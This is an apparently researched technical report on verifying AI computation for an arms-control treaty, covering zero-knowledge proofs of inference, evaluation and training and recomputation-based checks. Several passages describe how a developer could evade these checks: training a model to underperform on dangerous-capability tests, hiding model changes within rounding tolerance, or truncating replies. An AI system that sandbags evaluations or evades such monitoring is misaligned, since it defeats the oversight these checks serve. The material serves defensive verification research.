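| Total | 10 | 11 |
| First message | 4X + 3 | 5X + 3 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| Value at the challenge 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Second message | 13Y + 5 | 18Y + 5 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 5 + 23 = 28 |
| Value at the challenge 7 | 96 | 30 (131 − 101) |
| True value of g(5,7) | 96, so B accepts | 96, so B rejects |

A's false messages pass every check except the last. A avoids detection only if B happens to pick a challenge where the true and false lines cross. The lines 4X + 3 and 5X + 3 cross only at X = 0, so if B had picked 0 in the first round, both would have given 3, and A could have answered truthfully from then on. Two different lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges in each round lets A cheat successfully. Over two rounds, A's chance of success is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

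B also has to check that each message is a straight line, because a polynomial of degree 100 could have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 11 and still agree with 4X + 3 at 100 of the 101 points. In general, the soundness error is at most the sum of the degrees in each variable divided by the size of the field. Katz proves this theorem in *ZK Proofs*, one variable at a time.

A larger field reduces the 2% error. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a field with about 2²⁵⁵ elements. Doubling the size of the table adds only one round, so a table of a trillion numbers needs 40 rounds. With messages of degree one, the error would be 40/2²⁵⁵, which is less than 2⁻²⁴⁹. B also does little work, because it checks 40 short messages instead of adding up a trillion numbers.

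### Opening one value and hiding the rest

B cannot compute g(5,7) itself because it does not know the table, so A has to open its commitment at that one point. A plain hash would not allow this, because checking a hash requires the whole file.

One suitable commitment uses two public numbers, G and H, from a mathematical group in which raising a number to a power is easy but finding the power from the result (the discrete logarithm problem) is infeasible. To commit to a number a, A picks a secret random number r and publishes Gᵃ × Hʳ. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so anybody can multiply a commitment to 3 by a commitment to 6 to get a commitment to 9 without knowing either committed number.

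The value of g at any point is a weighted sum of the four table entries, with weights that depend only on the point. At (5,7) the weights are 24, −30, −28 and 35, so the value is 24 × 0 − 30 × 1 − 28 × 3 + 35 × 6 = 96. B raises each of the four commitments to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which gives a commitment to g(5,7). A then reveals the same weighted sum of its random numbers, and B uses it to check that the commitment contains 96. Practical systems, including Liang and colleagues' system, put a whole row of a table into each commitment and use another protocol to keep the opening short.

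The exchange is now sound, but it still leaks information about the sites' figures. B learns from the message 4X + 3 that two of the sites used 3 units in total and the other two used 7. If B also knows that every figure is a whole number between 0 and 10, it can work out all four from the second message.

A can prevent this with a mask, a technique that Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner (2017) study in *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications*. Before the exchange, A commits to a random polynomial, say m(x, y) = 37 + 58x + 12y, and announces its total over the four sites, which is 86 modulo 101. B replies with a random multiplier, say 2, and the two sides run sumcheck on g + 2m. The first message is then 34X + 74 instead of 4X + 3, and another mask could equally well have produced any other line that passes B's check. At the end, A opens only the combined value. Because B picks the multiplier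 after A has announced the mask's total, A could make a false total for the mask cancel out a false total for g only by a lucky guess.

Even a perfect mask doesn't hide the statement being proved. If B could demand the total for all four sites and then the total for the first three, it would learn the fourth site's figure by subtraction. The treaty therefore has to limit which questions B may ask.

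### Multiplication and lookup tables

For a simple total, B could have multiplied the four commitments together without using sumcheck. Sumcheck is useful when the sum contains products of secret numbers. Most of an AI model's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a sum of products. For example, the row (2, 3) times the column (4, 5) gives 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. Sumcheck works the same way for these sums, except that the messages have degree two.

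Liang and colleagues' proof works backwards through the model, starting from a claim about the output of the last layer. Sumcheck reduces this claim to one about that layer's weights and one about its input, which is the output of the layer before. This step is repeated back to the first layer. The only claims left are then about the text given to the model, which B knows, and about committed tables, each of which A opens at a single point.

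Some steps are not sums or products. A common one, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. No polynomial of low degree does this over a large range. A lookup argument instead uses a public table that lists every permitted pair of input and output. A then proves that each pair it used is in the table, without revealing which pairs it used.

Suppose the inputs run from −2 to 2, so that the table contains (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). A has used (−1, 0) once and (2, 2) twice. B picks a random number, say 10, and both sides merge each pair into one number by adding 10 times the output to the input. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22, and A's entries become −1, 22 and 22. A commits to how often it used each table entry. B then picks a second random number, β, and A proves this equation:

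1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) + 1/(β + 22) = 1/(β − 1) + 2/(β + 22)

The left side has one fraction for each pair that A used, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by A's count for that entry. If A had falsely used the pair (−1, 1), which merges into 9, the left side would contain 1/(β + 9). No table entry produces that fraction, so the sides would differ for almost every β. Both sides are sums, so A can prove them with sumcheck. B has to build the table itself, because otherwise A could substitute a table for a different function.

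Model weights are usually fractions, but the field contains only whole numbers, so Liang and colleagues multiply every weight by a fixed scale and round the result. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.3704 becomes 370. The proof is about this rounded copy, whose answers can differ slightly from the original model's.

### Replacing B's challenges with a hash

So far B has had to be online to send challenges, and only B is convinced at the end. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, B could have produced the record of the exchange by itself, so the record is not evidence to anyone else. This is harmless or even desirable in most uses of cryptography. But Marleau and colleagues point out that in arms control both sides may want to convince other states, which could suspect the two of faking the result together.

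In 1986, the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without the live verifier. A computes the challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. In the example, A hashes the statement, the commitments and the message 4X + 3, and converts the result into a number from 0 to 100, which replaces B's 5. If A changes the message, the challenge changes unpredictably, so A still has to fix each message before it learns the challenge. The finished proof is a file, and anyone can check it by recomputing the hashes.

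The drawback is that A can now retry in private. B would notice if A failed 50 times in a live exchange, but can't see A discard 50 failed files. With an error of 2/101, A would need about 50 attempts on average to forge a proof. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is ample when a live prover gets only one attempt, but a machine making a billion attempts a second would forge a proof in about 18 minutes on average. Designers therefore aim for about 2⁻¹²⁸. They must also ensure that the hash covers everything A could vary, and real systems have failed because their developers left something out.

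### Trusted setup

Before A can commit to anything, both sides need public parameters, which in the example are G and H. A must not know how G and H are related. If A knew that H = G⁴, it could claim that a commitment to 6 was a commitment to 10 by reducing its random exponent r by one, because G⁶ × Hʳ = G¹⁰ × Hʳ⁻¹. The two sides can prevent this by deriving G and H from the hash of a public phrase, so that nobody knows the relation.

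Some systems need parameters made from a secret. The KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, is a popular example because its commitments are very short. Whoever runs the setup picks a secret number s, publishes G raised to the powers 1, s, s², s³ and so on, and then deletes s. To commit to a polynomial f, A combines the published numbers into G raised to the power f(s). To prove that f(z) = y, A supplies G raised to the power (f(s) − y)/(s − z), which B can check without knowing s. A can compute this proof without s when y is correct, because f(X) − y is then exactly divisible by X − z. If y is wrong, the division leaves a remainder, and A would need s to compute the proof. Anyone who kept a copy of s could therefore prove false values.

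Rival states A and B can create the secret s together. Each picks a number and in turn uses its number to update the parameters, so that s is the product of the two. Neither state knows s unless it learns the other's number, so B only has to trust that it destroyed its own number. A third state that did not take part has to trust that A and B have not shared their numbers with each other, so states that want to rely on the proofs have reason to join the setup.

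Other systems use neither secret parameters nor discrete logarithms. Their commitments use only hash functions and depend on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same hash, according to *Frontiers and Open Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook.

### What rests on a hardness assumption

The table separates the parts of the example that follow from mathematics alone from those that could fail if somebody found a better algorithm.

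| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A true statement passes | Algebra |
| A false sum or lookup fails | Random challenges, even if A has unlimited computing power |
| The commitment hides its contents | A's random numbers, even if B has unlimited computing power |
| A cannot open the commitment to another value | The discrete logarithm problem being hard |
| A hash can replace B's challenges | The hash being unpredictable in the ways that matter |
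| Nobody can exploit the parameters | Nobody knowing how G and H are related or, with KZG, nobody having kept s |

A proof is only as sound as its weakest part. For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, Liang and colleagues calculate that the sumchecks and lookups together contribute a soundness error below 2⁻²⁰⁹. They calculate an error of about 2⁻¹²⁸ for each of the two parts that depend on a hardness assumption, so nearly all of the total comes from those two parts.

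No commitment can protect both sides unconditionally. If B cannot learn the contents even with unlimited computing power, every possible content must be consistent with the published string, so A could find a second way to open it if A had unlimited computing power. The designer therefore has to choose which side's protection depends on the other side's computing power being limited. The commitment in the example protects A's secrecy unconditionally. That suits a treaty, because A may want to keep its weights secret for decades, whereas B needs the commitment to bind A only until B has finished checking. If somebody solved the discrete logarithm problem 20 years from now, A could forge new proofs, but B still could not read the numbers inside the old commitments.

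### Where the proof stops

When B accepts the proof about the four sites, it knows that the numbers inside A's commitments add up to 10, but not whether those numbers are correct. If the fourth site performed 16 units and A committed to 6, every equation would still hold.

The warhead protocol has the same limit. Marleau and colleagues note that even if every object a host ever declared were identical, they could all be empty containers. Only the template connects the measurements to a real weapon, so the inspector needs reason to believe the template is genuine and has to guard it from its removal from the missile until the test. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes tracking warheads with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Such proofs can show that a state's declarations are consistent with each other, but inspectors still have to establish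 that the declarations describe real warheads. For A's training run, the equivalent of the template would be a measurement that B has reason to trust, such as a reading from a sealed meter that commits to its data before A can change them.

The equations also have to express what the treaty means. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson, 2025) gives the example of a multiplication program whose developer forgot the equation linking the product to its factors, so a prover could produce a valid proof that 2 × 5 = 100. Even with the right equations, a proof covers only the property they describe. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates, which show how well a committed model performs on texts the auditor chooses, should not be taken as a guarantee of the model's safety or origin.

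Finally, a proof that A performed one computation does not rule out others. A could have trained a second model on the same chips the following night. And if A has a fifth site that it never declared, the figures for the four declared sites still add up to 10.

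## Proving how a model was run or trained, and what it costs

A zero-knowledge proof can cover a single run of a model, a test of the model or its entire training. These computations differ enormously in size, and proofs of them support different claims in the treaty between A and B.

A proof of inference shows that a given output came from a committed model and a given input. To check that each deployed copy has the weights that passed the inspectorate's tests, B could pick replies from A's services and ask A to prove that the tested model produced them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report from FAR.AI, describes this use as technically tractable with current methods.

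A proof of evaluation shows that a committed model gets a certain score on a test. It supports the claim that the inspectorate tested the model A plans to deploy, and A can keep the weights secret during the test.

A proof of training shows that a declared training procedure, run on committed data, produced the committed weights. It supports A's report of how much compute a run used. Proofs of inference and evaluation don't show B how the weights were produced.

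### From single layers to whole models

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares every token with the ones before it, and more tables of weights then process each token separately. Early proof systems for AI handled small image classifiers. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, one of the first to handle transformers, in 2024. It used lookup arguments for the steps that are not sums or products, and Liang and colleagues still use parts of its code.

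*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so several machines can prove different layers at once. The prover commits to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and the verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. The proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes for 12 layers. Wang calculates a soundness error (the chance that a false proof is accepted) of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for 32 layers.

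The problem is that generating these proofs is slow. Proving one layer that represents each token by 128 numbers took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a layer with 256 numbers per token needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. Wang projects that a GPU could prove one pass through GPT-2 Small in about 14 minutes, but has not tested this.

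To save effort, B could check only some of the layers. Wang ranks layers by sensitivity, meaning how strongly small changes to them affect the output. In three models, the top half accounts for 62–86% of the total sensitivity, about ten percentage points more than a random half. But if A can predict which layers B will skip, it can alter those.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster system, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", or rules that slow AI development.

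Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts. Some of its layers contain 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token to one of them and to a block that all tokens share, so a token uses only about 17 billion weights. FlashProve proves only the computation that uses those weights and that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

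*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, describes the procedure. The provider first encodes the weights and commits to them, which takes about 39 minutes. The service then answers requests as usual. Later, a separate machine repeats the calculation from a record of the prompt and reply, logs the intermediate results and generates the proof. The verifier needs the commitment, the prompt and the reply to check the proof. The delay in producing the proof would be awkward for a customer who wants to block a tampered reply, but B is checking past conduct and can wait.

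Each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. A single proof takes 58 seconds on one H100, a common AI chip. A batch of 24 takes only 223 seconds because the proofs share part of the work of checking the weights. This gives the advertised speed of 110 tokens a second (24 × 1,024 / 223). In the main test, however, each proof confirmed only the first token after the prompt. Proofs that confirmed every token of the reply took no longer, but counting only reply tokens, the speed was about 39 tokens a second.

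A FlashProve proof takes up 18.78 MB and can be checked in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, and its 93.6 GB proof took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so better methods account for only part of the difference.

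### What the proof leaves out

Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists three restrictions on what FlashProve can prove. The context is at most 1,024 tokens, the model must use integer arithmetic, and the service must use greedy decoding, which always outputs the highest-scoring token.

Commercial services usually sample tokens instead, with or without a watermark, so their replies often contain tokens that were not the most probable. FlashProve cannot prove such replies. *Sable* (2026) presents a system that can also prove random choices, if they follow from a seed fixed in the statement. In principle, a proof could use a secret watermark key as the seed, which would also show that the service had applied its watermark.

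FlashProve also does not prove that a reply is complete. *Sable* points out that a reply with its end cut off still passes as a shorter reply. If a model first refused a dangerous request and then explained how to carry it out, A could show B only the refusal. *Sable*'s own proofs cover the rule that decides when the reply ends.

But *Sable*'s main proof is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and an observer could reconstruct secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. *Sable* therefore suits open-weight models but not models whose weights A wants to keep secret. FlashProve hides the weights but can use each commitment for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. It does not hide the model's architecture, which A may also want to keep secret.

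Some of these restrictions may not last long. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token window. That system also relies on integers, however, and the company calls its measurements alpha results. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

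### Proving 1% of the traffic

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM did for the same requests, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the ratio would be lower for a service that mostly writes.

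If A proved a random 1% of its traffic, it would need 72–94% more GPU time. If A secretly used another model for 300 replies, B would then have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Proving 0.1% would add 7–9% to the GPU time and give B the same chance of catching at least one of 3,000 substituted replies. Proving 0.01% would add less than 1% and give the same chance for 30,000.

For a service that answers 100 million requests a day, 30,000 replies are only 0.03% of the daily total. The smallest sample would show that A had not replaced the model wholesale, but no practical sample would reliably catch A using a secret model for a dozen important questions. In every case, A has to commit to its log of replies before B draws the sample.

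The absolute numbers are also manageable. Suppose A's services process a trillion tokens a day. Proving 1% of them would occupy about 1,050 H100s and produce nearly 10 million proofs a day, totaling about 180 terabytes. B could check them all with about 2,400 processor threads. A would use up each commitment in less than two days, then have to make a new one and show that it contained the same weights.

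Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. B needs the prompt and the reply to check a FlashProve proof, so checking a random sample would let B read conversations of A's citizens. NanoZK can hide the prompt behind a commitment, but B would still see the reply, which armed forces would be unlikely to accept.

Anthropic also suggests that companies could submit proofs of inference to show that their chips were serving models rather than training stronger ones. 孙 notes that such proofs cannot rule out that a company was also training at the same time. They also don't show which chips did the work. A could run the declared inference on a few efficient chips and train on the rest without B noticing, unless B knew from other evidence how much inference A's chips could do in a day.

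### Proving a rounded copy

AI chips use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the chip rounds after every operation. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same prompt.

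Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, and the order of additions doesn't matter. But rounding is not a field operation, so the prover needs extra equations for it. To prove that 2,345 divided by 100 rounds down to 23, the prover supplies the quotient 23 and the remainder 45. It then proves that 23 × 100 + 45 = 2,345 and uses a lookup table to show that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Without the lookup, the prover could claim a quotient of 24 and a remainder of −55.

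Repeating this after every floating-point operation would take a lot of computation. FlashProve, NanoZK and zkLLMPoT instead prove a quantised copy, in which whole numbers on a fixed scale replace the original values. The prover can then add up thousands of products exactly and round only the total. FlashProve used a version of Maverick that a third party had already reduced to four bits per weight, which allows only 16 different values before scaling. Its 72-fold overhead is relative to an 8-bit floating-point version in vLLM, so even that figure compares two different copies of the model.

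The copies usually behave alike. Wang found that NanoZK's lookup tables changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. But perplexity is an average, so the answers to some prompts may still differ. If the original scores "cold" at 12.31 and "grey" at 12.30 as the next word, a small rounding error can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then change.

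A could avoid the problem by serving the quantised copy itself, as long as the inspectorate tested that copy. If A serves the floating-point original but proves the outputs of the copy, some honest replies will fail the check. B must then tolerate some mismatches, and A can hide changes to the model within that tolerance. In principle, A could also train the original to have a dangerous ability that rounding removes. The inspectorate would find the copy harmless, and A's proofs about it would be valid, but the original would still have the ability.

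### Commit first, then choose the test

A test is a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, so A can build a proof of evaluation from proofs of inference. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) did this to show that a model with secret weights had reached a stated level of performance or fairness. At FlashProve's speed, proving a test of 500 short questions would take 21 batches, or about 78 minutes on one H100, so cost is no longer the main obstacle to proving a short test.

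The order of events matters more. If A knows the questions before it commits to a model, it can prepare a special model for them. zkLLMPoT, the system that Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, prevents this in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and what range of scores to accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and reveals them.
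4. The developer runs the committed model on these texts and proves the score.

The default score is the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss means that the model predicted the text better. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. The typical probability of the actual next token therefore rose from about 27% to 37%, a difference far larger than the rounding error in the proof. The auditor can choose other scores, such as how likely the model is to refuse harmful requests.

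For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 131 seconds on an A100, an older AI chip, and checking takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes about half an hour at their reported rate, but A has to do this only once per model. The researchers got the 131 seconds by adding up timings for separate components, which they measured on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and partly estimated from fitted curves, rather than by timing one complete proof about a real model. The figure also applies only when nobody else is using the chip, since the team saw slowdowns of up to 70 times on a shared one.

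The reported security of about 127 bits was calculated for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights, not for the one with 13 billion.

The protocol suits a market better than a treaty. Companies want high scores, and committing to a model first stops them from training it on the test questions. In a test for dangerous abilities, A wants a low score. It can train the model to perform badly on any question about nerve agents, for example, without knowing which questions will come up. A valid proof would then confirm a misleading score. Many dangerous abilities also appear only when a model works with tools over a long period, producing far more than 512 or 1,024 tokens.

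A also needs protection from the auditor. Liang and colleagues assume an auditor who follows the rules but may try to learn secrets from the messages. B could also spy through its choice of test texts. The system can report the loss on a single text, and an unusually low loss suggests that the model saw the text in training. If B had stolen one of A's military documents, it could submit the document as a test and learn whether A had trained on it. Zero knowledge would not prevent this, because the score is part of the statement that A proves. The treaty would have to let A see and reject test texts, or have an inspectorate trusted by both sides choose them.

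### Proving each step of training

Training repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, the model processes a batch of data, a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and an optimiser changes the weights slightly. A proof of training has to cover all three steps and show that each iteration starts from the weights the previous one produced.

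Liang and colleagues collected the running times of earlier systems. In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues introduced the first practical zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT), for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. For a model with about 1,000 weights, the commitment took over an hour and the proof took ten minutes. Confidential-DPproof, which also shows that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, needed 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and the auditor had to stay online throughout. ZKAudit takes 328 seconds per training iteration for an image classifier with 3.5 million weights. Kaizen takes 882 seconds per iteration for one with 10.1 million, but anyone can check the resulting proof in 0.13 seconds.

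Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference. With a scale of 1,000, a change of 0.0002 in a weight becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. Many optimiser steps are this small, so the weight would never move. The prover therefore needs a much finer scale, which produces larger numbers, and proving that a number lies within a larger range takes more computation.

The table gives the reported overhead of the main systems. The systems ran on different machines, so the figures allow order-of-magnitude comparisons but not a ranking.

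| System | Statement | Model | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | The output came from the committed model | One layer, 128 numbers per token | 94 seconds |
| VerInf | Same | 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Same | 400 billion weights | 223 seconds for 24 windows of 1,024 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed model gets this score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, summed from components |
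| zkPoT | The weights came from this training | 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, after about an hour to commit |
| Confidential-DPproof | Same, with a privacy guarantee | 41,000 weights | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | Same as zkPoT | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds per iteration |
| Kaizen | Same as zkPoT | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per iteration |

### How far away a frontier training run is

A model with a trillion weights is about 100,000 times as large as Kaizen's. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one iteration would take 2.8 years. This estimate is far too low, because an iteration for a large language model typically covers millions of tokens, while Kaizen's covered a small batch of images.

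FlashProve offers a better basis for estimating how long it would take to prove a training run. A model does about two operations per active weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. At 110 tokens a second for a model with 16 billion active weights, FlashProve proves about 3.5 × 10¹² operations a second on one chip. In A and B's treaty, a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, about 113 times as many. A training run at the treaty threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes 29,000 such chips 100 days. Proving it on 29,000 H100s would take about 31 years, and finishing the proof in 100 days would take about 3.3 million H100s.

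This estimate rests on three optimistic assumptions. The first is that proving an operation in the backward pass or the optimiser takes no more computation than proving one in ordinary inference. The second is that A can train with integers, or that B will accept a proof about a rounded version of the run. The third is that A can split the proof into millions of pieces and link them with little extra computation. If any of these is wrong, the estimate is too low.

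A developer might accept an overhead of 5%, which would require cutting FlashProve's overhead by a factor of more than 2,000. The mathematics does not obviously rule this out. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the ordinary method, while proving the result with sumcheck adds only about n². In zkLLMPoT, the sumchecks for the main weight tables take only 4–6 of the 41–59 seconds needed for the smaller models. More than half of the time goes to softmax, the attention step that turns scores into proportions and relies on lookups, so faster ways to prove such steps would help a great deal.

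### What a proof of training would be worth

A complete proof of training would let B calculate how much computation turned the starting weights into the finished ones. A could cheat by starting from weights it had already trained in secret. To prevent this, A and B could generate the starting weights together from random numbers that each contributes. The proof would then cover every step from random weights to the finished model.

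A could still hide computation through distillation. If A secretly trained a much larger model and used its answers as training data for the declared model, the proof would count only the smaller, declared run. B could ask A to prove where the data came from, but a commitment to the data does not prove its origin. The proof would also leave out abandoned runs that A used to try out settings before the declared run.

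A could commit to the weights at the start and end of each iteration, then prove only a random sample of the iterations. If 1% of a run's 100,000 iterations were false, checking 300 at random would again catch A about 95% of the time. At FlashProve's speed, this would add about a third to the cost of training. Repeating those 300 iterations on a trusted machine would add only 0.3%, but the machine would need access to A's weights and data.

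## Checking AI computation by sampling and recomputation

Rerunning a small part of A's work takes far less computation than proving all of it. A first commits to a record of the work, and B then randomly picks the parts for someone to recompute.

### Opening one path through a model

Anchuri and colleagues' lightweight check applies this idea within the computation of a single answer. A running model computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. In the simplest layers, each activation is a weighted sum of activations from the previous layer, passed through a simple function. The trace is the full list of activations.

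A commits to the trace with a Merkle tree. It hashes each piece of the trace, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, which is the commitment. To reveal a piece later, A sends B the piece and the neighbouring hashes along the path from that piece to the final hash, about 20 of them for a million pieces. B uses these to recompute the final hash and checks that it matches the commitment. A commits to the weights in the same way.

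B then picks a random number in the output, and A opens it together with the weights and activations that produced it. Suppose A claims an output of 10 from activations 3 and 4 with weights 2 and 1. B computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then picks one of the two activations at random and checks it against the previous layer. B repeats this until it reaches the prompt, which it knows. Checking scattered activations works less well, because two different models often have nearly the same activations in their early layers.

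For Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, Anchuri and colleagues committed to the trace in 5.8 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the model's computation. Their evidence took 12 milliseconds to check, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM's proof, but it was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB. FlashProve is now faster than zkLLM, taking about nine seconds per window in a batch, on a better chip but for a much larger model. Committing is therefore now closer to a thousand times faster than proving.

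### The statistical test sets the limit

Anchuri and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false output is at most the error of the path test plus the negligible chance that A breaks the commitment. If the path test misses 5% of false outputs, the whole check misses about 5%, and a longer hash would not lower that rate.

No one has proved a bound on the path test's error for real models, so the evidence consists of experiments and a conjecture. In the main experiment on a language model, the researchers compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version on 25 texts. The activations differed in every block of layers, by an average of 0.013 in the first block and 0.267 in the last. The researchers also tried to construct false traces that would pass the test, and none passed in about 3.5 million path evaluations. They conjecture that constructing such traces is hard in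 general, but they tried only a few strategies, and a state could spend years looking for better ones.

The formal guarantee covers only cases where A ran a different model and committed to that model's true trace. If a false trace differs from a valid one at a single point in a layer of 4,096 activations, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding that point. B would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

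The check is also not zero-knowledge, because A opens the values in plain form. Based on the reported sizes, each path reveals about 800,000 activations and a similar number of weights. After about 9,000 checks, A would have opened as many weights as Llama-2-7B contains, counting a weight again each time it is opened.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for disputes. It assumes that two parties run the same model and that at least one of them is honest. If their results differ, they repeatedly halve the trace to find the first step on which they disagree, and a referee recomputes only that step. For a trace of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. A third state with modest computers could therefore settle a dispute between A and B.

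### Why honest reruns disagree

All these checks are simplest if an honest rerun gives exactly the same numbers. On ordinary AI chips it often doesn't, because rounding varies with the chip, the software and the workload. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token. Cankaya found that a major update of Nvidia's software libraries changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

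A can blame this variation for a discrepancy caused by altered software, an undeclared task on the same chips, or information hidden in the choice of words. B can respond by measuring how suspicious the differences are, by agreeing on limits for them, or by eliminating them.

### Scoring the differences

DiFR measures how far each token is from the one a verifier would expect. Many services choose tokens by adding a random number to each possible token's raw score and picking the token with the highest total, which is a form of Gumbel-max sampling. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who has the seed, the model and the prompt can work out which token should have come next. If the service adds a watermark, the verifier also needs its key.

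Suppose "cold" has a raw score of 12.3 and "grey" has 12.1, and the seed adds 0.4 to "cold" and 0.9 to "grey". The totals are 12.7 and 13.0, so the service should have written "grey". If it wrote "cold", DiFR records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can easily explain a gap of 0.001, but 0.3 is harder to explain. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with that of honest services. It can process a finished reply all at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as writing it.

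In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. Karvonen and colleagues then used DiFR to try to detect a service that had secretly compressed its weights to four bits. With 300 tokens, DiFR scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Detecting milder compression, which affected only the model's working memory, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

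A second version compares short fingerprints of the activations. It detected the four-bit weights from two tokens. This method shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

DiFR is weaker when the honest machines vary. With two types of chip in the honest group, its standard score could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of Qwen3-30B-A3B's word choice. One honest program for running that model differed from the others about as much as the milder compression did, so the main comparison excluded it. A and B would have to negotiate which programs count as honest, and each one they added could make cheating harder to detect.

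### A tolerance for each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on how much two honest runs may differ at each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. One limit follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and holds for any chip that obeys them. The other comes from running the model on several types of chip, recording the differences and multiplying them by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

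The service publishes a commitment to its result, which becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set time. A challenger reruns the model, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single operation. If they split the disputed part into ten each round, they can search 1,000 operations in three rounds. A referee then checks whether the operation's result is within the theoretical limit. If it is, a committee reruns the operation and votes using a tighter, measured limit.

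In 1,000 honest runs, the system raised no false disputes, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Yao and colleagues also tested deliberate changes small enough to stay within the limits. None changed the model's answer under the measured limits, but up to 2.4% did under the theoretical limits that TAO uses. B therefore needs the committee for the hardest cases. TAO assumes that most committee members are honest, and that challengers have the weights and about as much computing power as the service. An international inspectorate could meet these conditions if A gave it access, but a public challenge system could not if the models were secret.

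### Bit-exact replay

Cankaya argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information. In tests with unmodified software, repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the chip type, software versions, weights, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size normally changes during service, so A would have to log one extra number for each pass through the model.

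Cankaya found real randomness only in software that lets parallel parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. This affected a few programs for models compressed to integers, and a treaty could ban those programs.

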